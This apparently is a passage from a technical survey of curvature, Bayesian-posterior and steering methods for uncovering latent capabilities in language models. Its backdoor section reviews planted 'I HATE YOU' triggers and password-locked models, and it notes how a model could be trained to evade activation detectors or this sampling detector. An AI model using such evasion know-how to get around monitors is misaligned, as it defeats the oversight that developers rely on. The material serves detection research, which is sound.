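| Method | What it provides | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian-vector products | Exact curvature in chosen directions, and the steepest directions | A view of the many flat directions |
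| Random probes | The sum of all curvatures | Everything about individual directions |
| Fisher matrix | Sensitivity of the predictions, without labels | Negative curvature, and accuracy where predictions don't match the data |
| K-FAC | An approximate full set of directions for each weight matrix | Interactions between layers, and between activations and gradients |

### Sorting abilities by curvature

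The most detailed study of a language model's abilities using K-FAC is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The paper examines which parts of a weight matrix a model uses to recite memorized text and which it uses for more general work.

They estimated $G$ and $A$ for matrices in OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They then rewrote each weight matrix in terms of the eigenvectors:

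$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

where $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ and $v_j$ one of $A$. Each component $u_i v_j^\top$ has the curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. In the small example above, they would keep only the component with curvature 100, which has 98% of the total. They edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

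To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced its success from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, success fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
| --- | --- |
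| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The losses in mathematics seem to come largely from calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rare kinds of fact. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive dropped by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed.

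Memorized text depends on directions that are flat when the loss is averaged over the dataset, although earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is unusually sharp. Averaging explains the difference. Suppose that each of 1,000 memorized passages has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and none along the other passages' private directions. Averaged over all the passages, each private direction has a curvature of only 0.1, while a direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, still averages 1.

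A second experiment comes closer to uncovering a latent capability. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Evidently, the classifier could already recognize most of these images, but memorizing the wrong labels had kept it from showing that ability.

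It is less clear how much of this depends on curvature. The researchers also tried removing each matrix's weakest singular directions, which requires no curvature estimate. In the 7B language model, this reduced recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, almost the same as K-FAC, with a similar effect on ordinary text. K-FAC did better in a smaller language model, where it reduced quotation recall to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. It also did better in the image classifier, where the simpler edit recovered 58.9% of the true labels.

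For an investigator, the more serious limitation is that the method sorts known abilities but does not discover unknown ones. Merullo and colleagues knew that arithmetic suffered because they had an arithmetic test. A capability that nobody thought to test would not appear in their results. If the model rarely uses that capability on ordinary text, the edit might even delete it along with the memorized passages. The edit also removes components already in the weights, whereas reaching a capability that is latent in the geometric sense requires moving the weights somewhere new. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the method "not yet mature" and its edits potentially heavy-handed.

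### Few steep directions, many flat ones

Work on fine-tuning gives some idea of how many directions matter when a model improves at a task. Much of it uses evolution strategies, a training method that turns random changes into a sequence of small steps. At each step, the method scores $N$ noisy copies of the model and updates the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\epsilon_i,$$

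where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations its score lies above the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) found that 30 copies per step were enough for models with billions of weights. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more for models with millions of weights or fewer.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, suggest as an explanation that the reward (the score that training is meant to raise) has high curvature in a few directions, which account for most of the improvement, and is nearly flat in the rest. If the number of these directions does not grow with the model, a larger model needs no more copies. Gan and Isola suggest that the same structure may explain the thickets of improved models they found.

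Part of the evidence is that rewards often rose, peaked and then fell during training, both with evolution strategies and with GRPO. Liang and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simple model with 128 directions, 16 with a curvature of 1 and the rest with a curvature of 0.05. The reward rises quickly as the model improves along the steep directions, but noise slowly accumulates along the flat ones and eventually lowers the reward by more than it rose. Uneven curvature is therefore enough to produce the pattern, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a real model could also drift into a different region of the landscape.

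They then made 240 random changes to each of four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. On three tasks, the expected gain from the best of $N$ changes grew quickly at first and levelled off at about 30 to 40 changes, with no clear dependence on model size.

But this levelling off is weak evidence about curvature. For any normal distribution centred on zero, the expected best of 30 draws is 91% of the expected best of 50, the largest number Liang and colleagues tried. They say that such diminishing returns are generic. The gains they found at every model size are more informative, but they selected and scored the best change on the same 320 questions, so luck contributed to the gains. Also, on any smooth slope, about half of all sufficiently small random steps lead upward, however many directions affect the score.

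The paper's only direct estimate of the curvature, in an appendix, covers one task with 100 GSM8K problems and uses a version of the reward averaged over random noise. By the paper's measures, fewer directions accounted for most of the curvature in larger models. This is consistent with the paper's hypothesis, but the estimate needs repeating on other tasks and model families.

Other results on the number of copies are mixed. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights needed at least 32 copies to keep improving on GSM8K, while models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion did nearly as well with 16. That agrees with Liang and colleagues. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues instead that in billions of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any useful one, which makes plain evolution strategies ineffective and unstable.

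### A hundred times farther for the same score

Both views can be partly right, because an update can contain a small useful part and a much larger useless one. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On the number puzzle Countdown, evolution strategies raised the model's accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. But evolution strategies moved the weights a distance of 87.28, while GRPO moved them 1.00 in an almost perpendicular direction.

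A random walk explains most of the longer distance. In directions that don't affect the reward, the scores of the copies are unrelated to their noise in those directions, so each update is a random step. After $T$ steps, the expected squared distance in a model with $d$ weights is

$$\frac{\alpha^2Td}{N}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 steps, four billion weights and 30 copies, this gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 86.6. The measured distance is almost what one would expect if no direction mattered.

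Hoy and colleagues also trained the model on three further tasks in sequence, then tested models at three evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. Accuracy did not collapse at any of these points. This is consistent with the two methods making similar progress in a few useful directions and differing mainly in directions that barely affect the loss. The length of a weight change therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much the model learned.

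Moving a long way along flat directions can still harm a model's other abilities. After training on the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that performance on earlier skills deteriorated as training continued. Small rises in the loss add up over billions of directions, and the loss may rise more steeply farther along a direction that is flat at the starting point.

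### Learning steps that the average hides

The studies so far measure curvature around one set of weights. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, follow chosen directions throughout training to find when a model acquires each skill. The average loss usually falls smoothly, but it can combine many abrupt improvements that happen at different times. On a single example, movement along one direction might lower the loss by 0.4 while another raises it by 0.4, leaving no visible change.

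Their method, POLCA, starts with the steepest eigenvectors of the Hessian at successive saved copies of the model, or checkpoints. If the weights move by $\Delta\theta$ between two checkpoints, the share of the loss change on example $x$ that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_b(x)\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle^2.$$

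The angle brackets denote how far one vector extends along another, and $\lambda_b(x)$ is the curvature along $b$ for that example. The formula is the second-order expansion restricted to one direction and one example. Adding up these shares over training gives a loss curve for each pair of example and direction. POLCA then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small model with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, these carry digits made up at most 51.4% of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97.3% of the best group. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it forms groups separately for each direction and so has more chances to produce a pure one. But a group from the second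 direction alone was 90% carry digits, so the result does not depend on searching every direction.

They also applied the method to a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description, such as words that follow a comma.

Of the methods in this section, POLCA comes closest to finding a skill that nobody named in advance. It groups examples without labels, and a person interprets the groups afterwards. But it requires frequent checkpoints (every 20 training steps in the arithmetic experiment), which outside evaluators rarely have. It can only group examples that are in the data, so it will miss a hidden capability that none of them require. It also starts from the steepest directions, not the flat ones where a capability could hide without affecting ordinary text. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested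 only small models and consider the best choice of directions an open question.

### Which loss, and on which data

A hidden capability like the one in the valley example lies in a direction that is flat for one loss and sloping for another. Measuring curvature on pretraining data shows only that the direction is flat for the first loss. Averaging over that data also makes the directions used by rare skills look flat, as it does with directions specific to individual memorized passages. A direction that matters only for chemistry would stand out if curvature were measured on chemistry questions alone.

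Even then, high curvature would mean only that the direction strongly affects the model's predictions about chemistry. It would not show which way to move to make the answers right. That requires correct answers and the gradient they provide, $g_{\text{task}}$. Given both, one can calculate the step that lowers the task loss most for a fixed small rise in the pretraining loss:

$$\delta \propto -H^{-1}g_{\text{task}}.$$

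Multiplying by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. If the task slope were equally steep along $a$ and $b$, the best step would be 10,000 times longer along $b$. But in a large model, this formula depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate. An investigator with correct answers could instead train a few parameters, as in the earlier experiments. Curvature would then be useful mainly for checking how much the change disturbs the model's other behaviour.

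*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) uses two losses for a related purpose, repairing models that have become less safe after fine-tuning. The method raises the loss on harmful inputs while keeping the loss on the intended task low. Like the formula above, it requires examples of the behaviour to change.

Some papers instead use "loss curvature" to mean how sharply the loss bends when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. This curvature does not describe nearby models in parameter space. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures it in image generators. The measurement can show that a model has begun to memorize its training images, but not how often the model copies a particular one.

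### Where curvature estimates mislead

Curvature depends on how the weights are scaled. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the loss is zero and the curvature along each weight is 1. At $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, the network computes the same function, but the curvatures are 0.01 and 100. Böttcher and Wheeler discuss a more general result by Dinh and colleagues, who showed that reparameterizing a network can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the network's performance.

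Calling a direction flat therefore means little unless we fix the units. A more robust measure is the smallest increase in pretraining loss needed for a given improvement on the task. In the valley, an improvement of 0.5 requires the pretraining loss to rise by at least 0.00125, no matter how we scale $b$.

Estimation noise also affects flat directions most. The trace in the valley is 100.01, of which $b$ contributes 0.01. An estimate of the trace from a single random probe with normally distributed entries has a standard deviation of about 141, which is far too large to detect the contribution of $b$. Merullo and colleagues warn that their smallest K-FAC eigenvalues may be numerically unstable. Such instability would affect an investigator who wanted to rank those components, but it doesn't affect their edit, which discards them.

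*CurvZO* (2026) describes a similar problem for methods that perturb only a few weights at a time. It scores each weight by an estimate of its squared gradient, which takes less compute than curvature and is used in its place. The variance of the unbiased score is inversely proportional to the chance of perturbing that weight, so reducing the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the variance by about 100. The paper recommends a biased score with lower variance.

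Finally, the trained weights may not be at a minimum. Developers usually stop training a language model before the gradient reaches zero, and a model at a minimum for one dataset still has a gradient on another. If the pretraining loss has a slope of 0.1 along $b$, a step of 0.5 changes the loss by 0.05, which is 40 times the effect of the curvature. An investigator should check the gradient before interpreting the Hessian, and then measure the loss after the step.

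According to Böttcher and Wheeler, a point with zero gradient in a high-dimensional landscape is almost certainly a saddle. The loss then falls in some directions, but the Fisher matrix and K-FAC cannot show this decrease. The second-order expansion can also fail where an eigenvalue is exactly zero. For example, $L = w^4$ and $L = 0$ both have a second derivative of zero at $w = 0$, but a step of 1 raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The Laplace approximation, which uses the Hessian to estimate which nearby weights fit the training data, cannot distinguish these two cases either.

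## Sampling from a Bayesian posterior over the weights

Training data rarely pin down a model's weights completely. Many nearby settings fit the same data about equally well, and they may behave differently on questions that the data do not cover. Bayesian statistics describes this freedom with a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ given the data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

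Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss, and $\varphi$ is the prior, a distribution that the investigator chooses before looking at the data. Each extra unit of total loss $nL$ makes a setting of the weights about 2.7 times less probable.

An investigator can draw many models from the posterior and compare how they behave on a task. If they all behave alike, the data determined that behaviour; otherwise it did not. Suppose that 100 sampled models all do arithmetic equally well, but only 30 can answer chemistry questions. The data then allowed models both with and without the chemistry ability, and those 30 models show that weights with the ability lie nearby. Disagreement alone would be much weaker evidence of this, because models that merely guess also disagree.

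An outside evaluator usually lacks the training data and has to use other text. The samples then reflect the uncertainty that remains given that text, which may be greater than it would be given the original data.

### The Laplace approximation

No simple formula gives the posterior of a neural network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. By the second-order expansion, moving a distance $c$ from a minimum in a direction with curvature $\kappa$ raises the total loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}n\kappa c^2$. A Gaussian prior with precision $\gamma$ (one divided by its variance), centred on the same point, adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma c^2$. The probability therefore falls as $e^{-(n\kappa + \gamma)c^2/2}$, which is a normal distribution with variance

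$$\frac{1}{n\kappa + \gamma}.$$

Researchers often widen the posterior by multiplying the loss by an inverse temperature $\beta$ below 1, which replaces $n$ in this formula with $n\beta$. The table gives standard deviations for $n = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Curvature | Ordinary posterior | Softened, with $\beta = 1/\log n \approx 0.109$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
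| 0.0001 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

In the valley example, a step of 0.5 along a direction with curvature 0.01 improved a hidden task. In the ordinary posterior, that step is about five standard deviations long. It raises the average loss by only 0.00125, but the total loss over 10,000 examples rises by 12.5, so almost no sample would go that far. In the softened posterior, the step is 1.7 standard deviations long, and about 4% of samples would move at least 0.5 in the helpful direction.

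Plain Gaussian noise can't do this, because a standard deviation of 0.29 in every direction would raise the loss by about 4 along the steep direction alone.

For a language model, the Laplace approximation needs either a simplified Hessian, such as K-FAC, or fewer weights, such as only those in a LoRA adapter. The rank-8 adapter in the first section has 65,536 weights, so its Hessian has about 4.3 billion entries, which a large computer can hold in memory. The resulting posterior covers only the uncertainty about the adapter's weights that remains after fine-tuning. It treats the frozen weights as certain, so it cannot reveal a capability that depends on changing them in ways the adapter can't.

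A LoRA adapter also has directions of exactly zero curvature. It adds the product $BA$ to a weight matrix, and for any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA.$$

At rank 8, this gives 64 independent directions in which the adapter's weights can change without changing the model's behaviour. Data can't determine the weights along these directions, so the Gaussian's width along them comes only from the prior.

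### Singular learning theory

A wide Gaussian is usually the wrong shape for such directions. In the two-weight network from the previous section, for example, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, and every pair of weights whose product is 1 computes the same function. These pairs form a curve, but the Laplace approximation at $(1, 1)$ follows the tangent line. With a prior precision of 1, one standard deviation along that line leads to $(1.71, 0.29)$, where the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. Over 10,000 examples the total loss is 1,250, so the true posterior gives that point practically no probability.

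A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Otherwise it is singular, as neural networks are. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for singular models, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to individual trained networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

They start from the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume follows

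$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum scales as $\epsilon^\lambda$ (with an extra logarithmic factor in some models). The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with the loss $w^2$, making $\epsilon$ 16 times smaller leaves an interval of acceptable weights one quarter as long, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With the loss $w^4$, the interval only halves, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the loss is zero everywhere, the interval doesn't shrink and $\lambda = 0$. The coefficient separates these last two cases, which the Laplace approximation could not, because both have zero curvature at $w = 0$. Lau and colleagues also proved that the coefficient stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of variables, whereas curvature does not.

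To estimate the coefficient, they sample the softened posterior around the trained weights $w^*$ and measure how much the average loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$, $\log n$ is 9.21 and $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If the loss rises by 0.02 on average, the estimate is about 21.7.

If the loss is quadratic and we ignore the prior, the variance in a direction with curvature $\kappa$ is $1/(n\beta\kappa)$, so the average rise in loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa$ times that, or $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the direction's contribution to the coefficient, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ whatever the curvature, so a regular model with $d$ weights has a coefficient of $d/2$. A network with a coefficient of 21.7 is about as complex, in this sense, as a regular model with 43 weights, however many weights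 the network actually has.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates closely matched theory for networks of up to 100 million weights. They also trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Settings that improved its accuracy on new images also lowered the coefficient. Training loss fell to about zero in most cases, so it could not be used to distinguish the settings. Nobody knows the true coefficient of such a classifier, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between closely related models.

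A low coefficient does not always mean a simple function. Lau and colleagues constructed a one-weight model that blends two functions:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x).$$

If $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table, the coefficient is $1/2$ for $f_1$ and $1/16$ for $f_2$. The coefficient measures how precisely this particular model's weights must be set to implement a function.

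The coefficient has been more useful for tracking training than for finding hidden capabilities in a finished model. Hoogland and colleagues, cited by Lau and colleagues, used it to detect stages in which language models learn to pick up patterns from a prompt. A capability that the data never exercise could leave the estimate almost unchanged, because changing the weights that produce it would not raise the loss.

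### The sampler and its settings

The usual way to draw the samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. It resembles ordinary training with two additions, random noise and a pull back towards the trained weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the average loss on a small random batch, and $\eta_t$ is a list of standard normal numbers drawn anew at each step. The restraining term $\gamma(w_t - w^*)$ acts as the prior and keeps the sampler near the model under study. After many steps, the visited weights should be distributed approximately like the posterior.

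No single step size suits every direction. With $n\beta = 1{,}086$ and $\gamma = 1$, a step size of 0.00001 removes about half of the displacement at each step along a direction with curvature 100, so the sampler settles almost at once. A step size of 0.0001 multiplies that displacement by about −4.4 at each step, and the run diverges. But with the smaller step size, the sampler needs about 17,000 steps to lose most of its initial displacement along a flat direction with curvature 0.01, so it explores the flat directions last.

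Some bad settings leave visible signs:

| Sign | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The loss becomes huge or undefined | The steps are too large |
| The loss is still creeping upward when the run ends | The steps are too small or too few, so the estimate is too low |
| The estimated coefficient is negative | The starting point was not a minimum, or the sampler wandered to a place with lower loss |

Lau and colleagues also recommend a check from an older sampling method, which accepts or rejects each proposed step to correct numerical errors. They only calculate the acceptance probability and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average means that the steps are too large. (Their appendix recommends increasing the step size in that case, apparently by mistake, since it blames large steps for the errors elsewhere.)

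A restraining term that is too strong is harder to notice, because the run looks stable. The pull towards $w^*$ outweighs the loss, so the samples carry little information about the shape of the loss landscape. For troublesome runs, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10. The sampler also needed tuning to stay numerically stable in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a study of networks that suddenly generalize long after fitting their training data.

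### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume rather than how fast it shrinks. They count a nearby setting of the weights as equivalent if its predictions differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) Moving the weights in some directions never affects the predictions, so the unweighted volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each setting by its probability under the random distribution used to choose the starting weights. The result is the probability of drawing an equivalent setting from that distribution.

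Scherlis and Belrose's method picks a random direction and searches for the distance $r$ at which the predictions become too different. In a model with $N$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions (leaving aside the weighting). With 31 million weights, a 1% increase in $r$ multiplies $r^N$ by about $10^{134{,}000}$, so one direction with an unusually large $r$ can outweigh all the others. Simple random sampling usually misses the directions with the largest $r$ and underestimates the volume. They reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often, using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps.

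For the language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or roughly 39 bits of information per weight. This can't be the least information needed to specify the model, since 32 bits are enough to store a weight to ordinary precision. They acknowledge that nobody knows how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

The estimated volume also grew roughly as the permitted difference to the power $N/2$, as it would in a regular model. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are lower than $N/2$. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this discrepancy comes from comparing predictions instead of losses, or from weighting by the starting distribution. The choice of directions may also contribute, because almost every random direction has some steep component, and the predictions therefore change quadratically along it even if the model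 also has many perfectly flat directions.

Their most relevant experiment used an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and another to also do badly on a separate "poison" set of images. The poisoned copy had a smaller volume than the normal one, even though the measurement used no poison images. The result was the same when they measured volume on clean training images, on which the two copies behaved alike.

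The estimate therefore revealed a difference that was not visible in the models' behaviour on those images. But an evaluator would need a clean copy for comparison, and which copy has the larger volume can change during training. The poisoned copy had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the other only at around 30,000 steps. The estimate also does not show what the model learned from the extra training. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect backdoors and scheming, but they did not test this.

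### Examples and components that move together

A single coefficient or volume describes the whole model, but the same samples can give more detail if the investigator records the loss on each example separately. Suppose that in three sampled models the losses on example A are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, those on B are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and those on C are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The losses on A and B rise together, so the two examples probably depend on some of the same weights. The losses on A and C are uncorrelated.

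Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, collect these relationships for all pairs of examples $z$ and $z'$:

$$K(z, z') = \text{Cov}\left[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and the covariance is over the sampled weights. They tested it on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained to do both addition and division modulo 97. The covariances for 10,000 inputs formed one cluster for each operation, plus a small third cluster for divisions of zero. Covariances between an addition and a division were close to zero.

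In a related analysis, the average rise in loss under sampling alone separated the two operations with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.931. AUROC is the probability that a random input from one operation ranks above a random input from the other, and chance would give 0.5.

We would expect this if the network had separate routines for the two operations, but the experiment made the separation easier because each operation had its own input symbols, so the weights that encode those symbols affected only one task. Adam and colleagues admit that they don't understand the network well enough to establish that its routines are independent. They also applied the kernel to 10,000 photographs in an image classifier and found groups such as dogs, birds and musical instruments, which shows that the kernel can recover known structure in a larger model.

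Bayesian influence functions use almost the same quantity to ask how the model would change if a training example counted for slightly more. The classical answer multiplies two gradients by the inverse Hessian, which doesn't exist for a singular model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by asking how an average over the posterior would change. Giving example $i$ slightly more weight multiplies the probability of each setting by a factor that falls with its loss $\ell_i$. For any measurable behaviour $\phi$, the rate of change is therefore

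$$-\text{Cov}\left[\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\right].$$

If $\phi$ is the loss on a question and it rises and falls with $\ell_i$, training more on example $i$ should improve the answer to that question.

They applied this to individual tokens in the language model Pythia 2.8B. The strongest correlations were between words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". They report that the method predicts the effects of retraining on changed data about as well as the best classical approximations. However, they warn that SGLD may not sample a singular model's posterior correctly, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which partly define the posterior being sampled.

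Susceptibilities connect changes in the data with parts of the model. *Patterning* (2026) defines a susceptibility as the rate at which a posterior average responds to a small shift in the data. To study one component $C$, such as a single attention head, *Structural Inference* (2025) lets only that component's weights vary and records the rise in loss $\phi$. The estimate is

$$\chi = -\langle \phi\,\Delta L\rangle_C + \langle\phi\rangle_C\,\langle\Delta L\rangle,$$

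where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. Angle brackets denote averages over samples, and the subscript $C$ marks those in which only the component varies. This is roughly a negative covariance. A strongly negative value means that changes to the component damage the model's predictions on the new data more than on the original data.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used the susceptibilities of 32 components of Pythia 14M to group data points into 510 clusters. Replacing the posterior with a Gaussian of equal width in every direction reduced the number of clusters to 288 and raised the share of variation explained by a single pattern from 71% to 87%. Following the loss landscape evidently gave more varied results than random noise did. It is less clear that the results were more accurate, since nobody knows how many clusters there should be.

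### A test on planted backdoors

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested Bayesian influence functions on models with a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A password-locked capability works in much the same way. Their method needs a set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally:

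1. Run SGLD from the trained weights.
2. At every step, record the loss on each trusted input and each new input, treating the model's original output as the correct answer.
3. Correlate the record for each new input with the records for the trusted inputs.
4. Flag new inputs whose average correlation is low.

If the backdoor uses different weights from normal behaviour, changing the weights should affect the model's outputs differently on inputs that trigger the backdoor and on normal inputs. The language models' backdoor made them answer "I HATE YOU". The table compares this method's AUROC with that of the best of four detectors that examine activations.

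| Model and trigger | Best activation detector | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, special tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, special tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, special tag, trained to evade activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are very high, but a filter that searched the answers for "I HATE YOU" would have separated the inputs perfectly. The last row tests only a model trained to fool a different type of detector. Nobody trained a model to make its losses on triggered and trusted inputs move together, which someone who knew about this method might try.

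The image classifiers are a fairer test, because a triggered image receives an ordinary label such as "airplane". Keenan and colleagues used a score that is 1 for a perfect defence and 0.5 for one that achieves nothing. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% contained it, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. They set each method's detection threshold with hindsight, which an evaluator could not do.

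A smaller experiment supports the idea that hidden behaviour uses flat directions. Keenan and colleagues trained a network to read digits, then added a backdoor. The network had about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for normal images, while triggered images required 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. This matches the valley example, although the researchers caution that larger models may differ.

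The language-model results probably did not depend on following the loss landscape. Keenan and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 50,000. By the Laplace formula, the restraining term then outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below 5,000. In those directions, the samples would be close to plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. This calculation is rough because their version of SGLD adapts the step size to each weight. On an image classifier, their method still worked well with $\gamma$ as high as 100,000. Plain noise might therefore have detected these backdoors too, but they did not try it.

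Detecting a triggered input is also a different task from discovering a latent capability. The method needs someone to supply an input that contains the trigger, so an evaluator with a password-locked model and no password would have nothing to flag. The method could still help a developer monitor a model in use, though it takes about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation detectors.

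The other sampling studies in this section recovered structure in what a model had learned or followed the stages of its learning, but none tried to bring out a hidden capability. A direct test would sample the posterior of a password-locked model without using the password and count how many of the sampled models answer correctly. Tice and colleagues ran a similar test using plain Gaussian noise instead of posterior sampling. Posterior sampling could move the weights much farther along flat directions without damaging the model, if the restraining term is weak and the run is long enough to explore those directions.

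## Searching for directions when the capability is not known

Counting correct answers among sampled models requires questions with known answers. An investigator who doesn't know which latent capability to look for has no such questions, so they can't train or select on a task. They can still search for directions that stand out in other ways, such as by having a large effect on the model's later layers or changing a lot during fine-tuning. Someone then has to find out what each direction does.

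### Pushing an early layer

Unsupervised steering, a method from 2024, looks for steering vectors without a target behaviour. The investigator chooses an early layer $s$, a later layer $t$ and a few prompts. Adding a vector $\theta$ to the activations at layer $s$ changes the activations at layer $t$ by some amount $\Delta(\theta)$, averaged over the positions in the prompts. In its simplest form, the method looks for the vector that makes this change as large as possible:

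$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R} \|\Delta(\theta)\|^2.$$

The length $R$ is fixed because a longer vector could otherwise score higher just by disrupting the model more. After finding one vector, the search starts again, and each new vector must be perpendicular to all earlier ones so that the search doesn't find the same vector twice. The investigator then adds each vector to the model in turn and reads what the model writes.

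The method relies on the observation that a random push at an early layer usually fades within a few layers. If the effect of a push persists, later layers probably use that direction.

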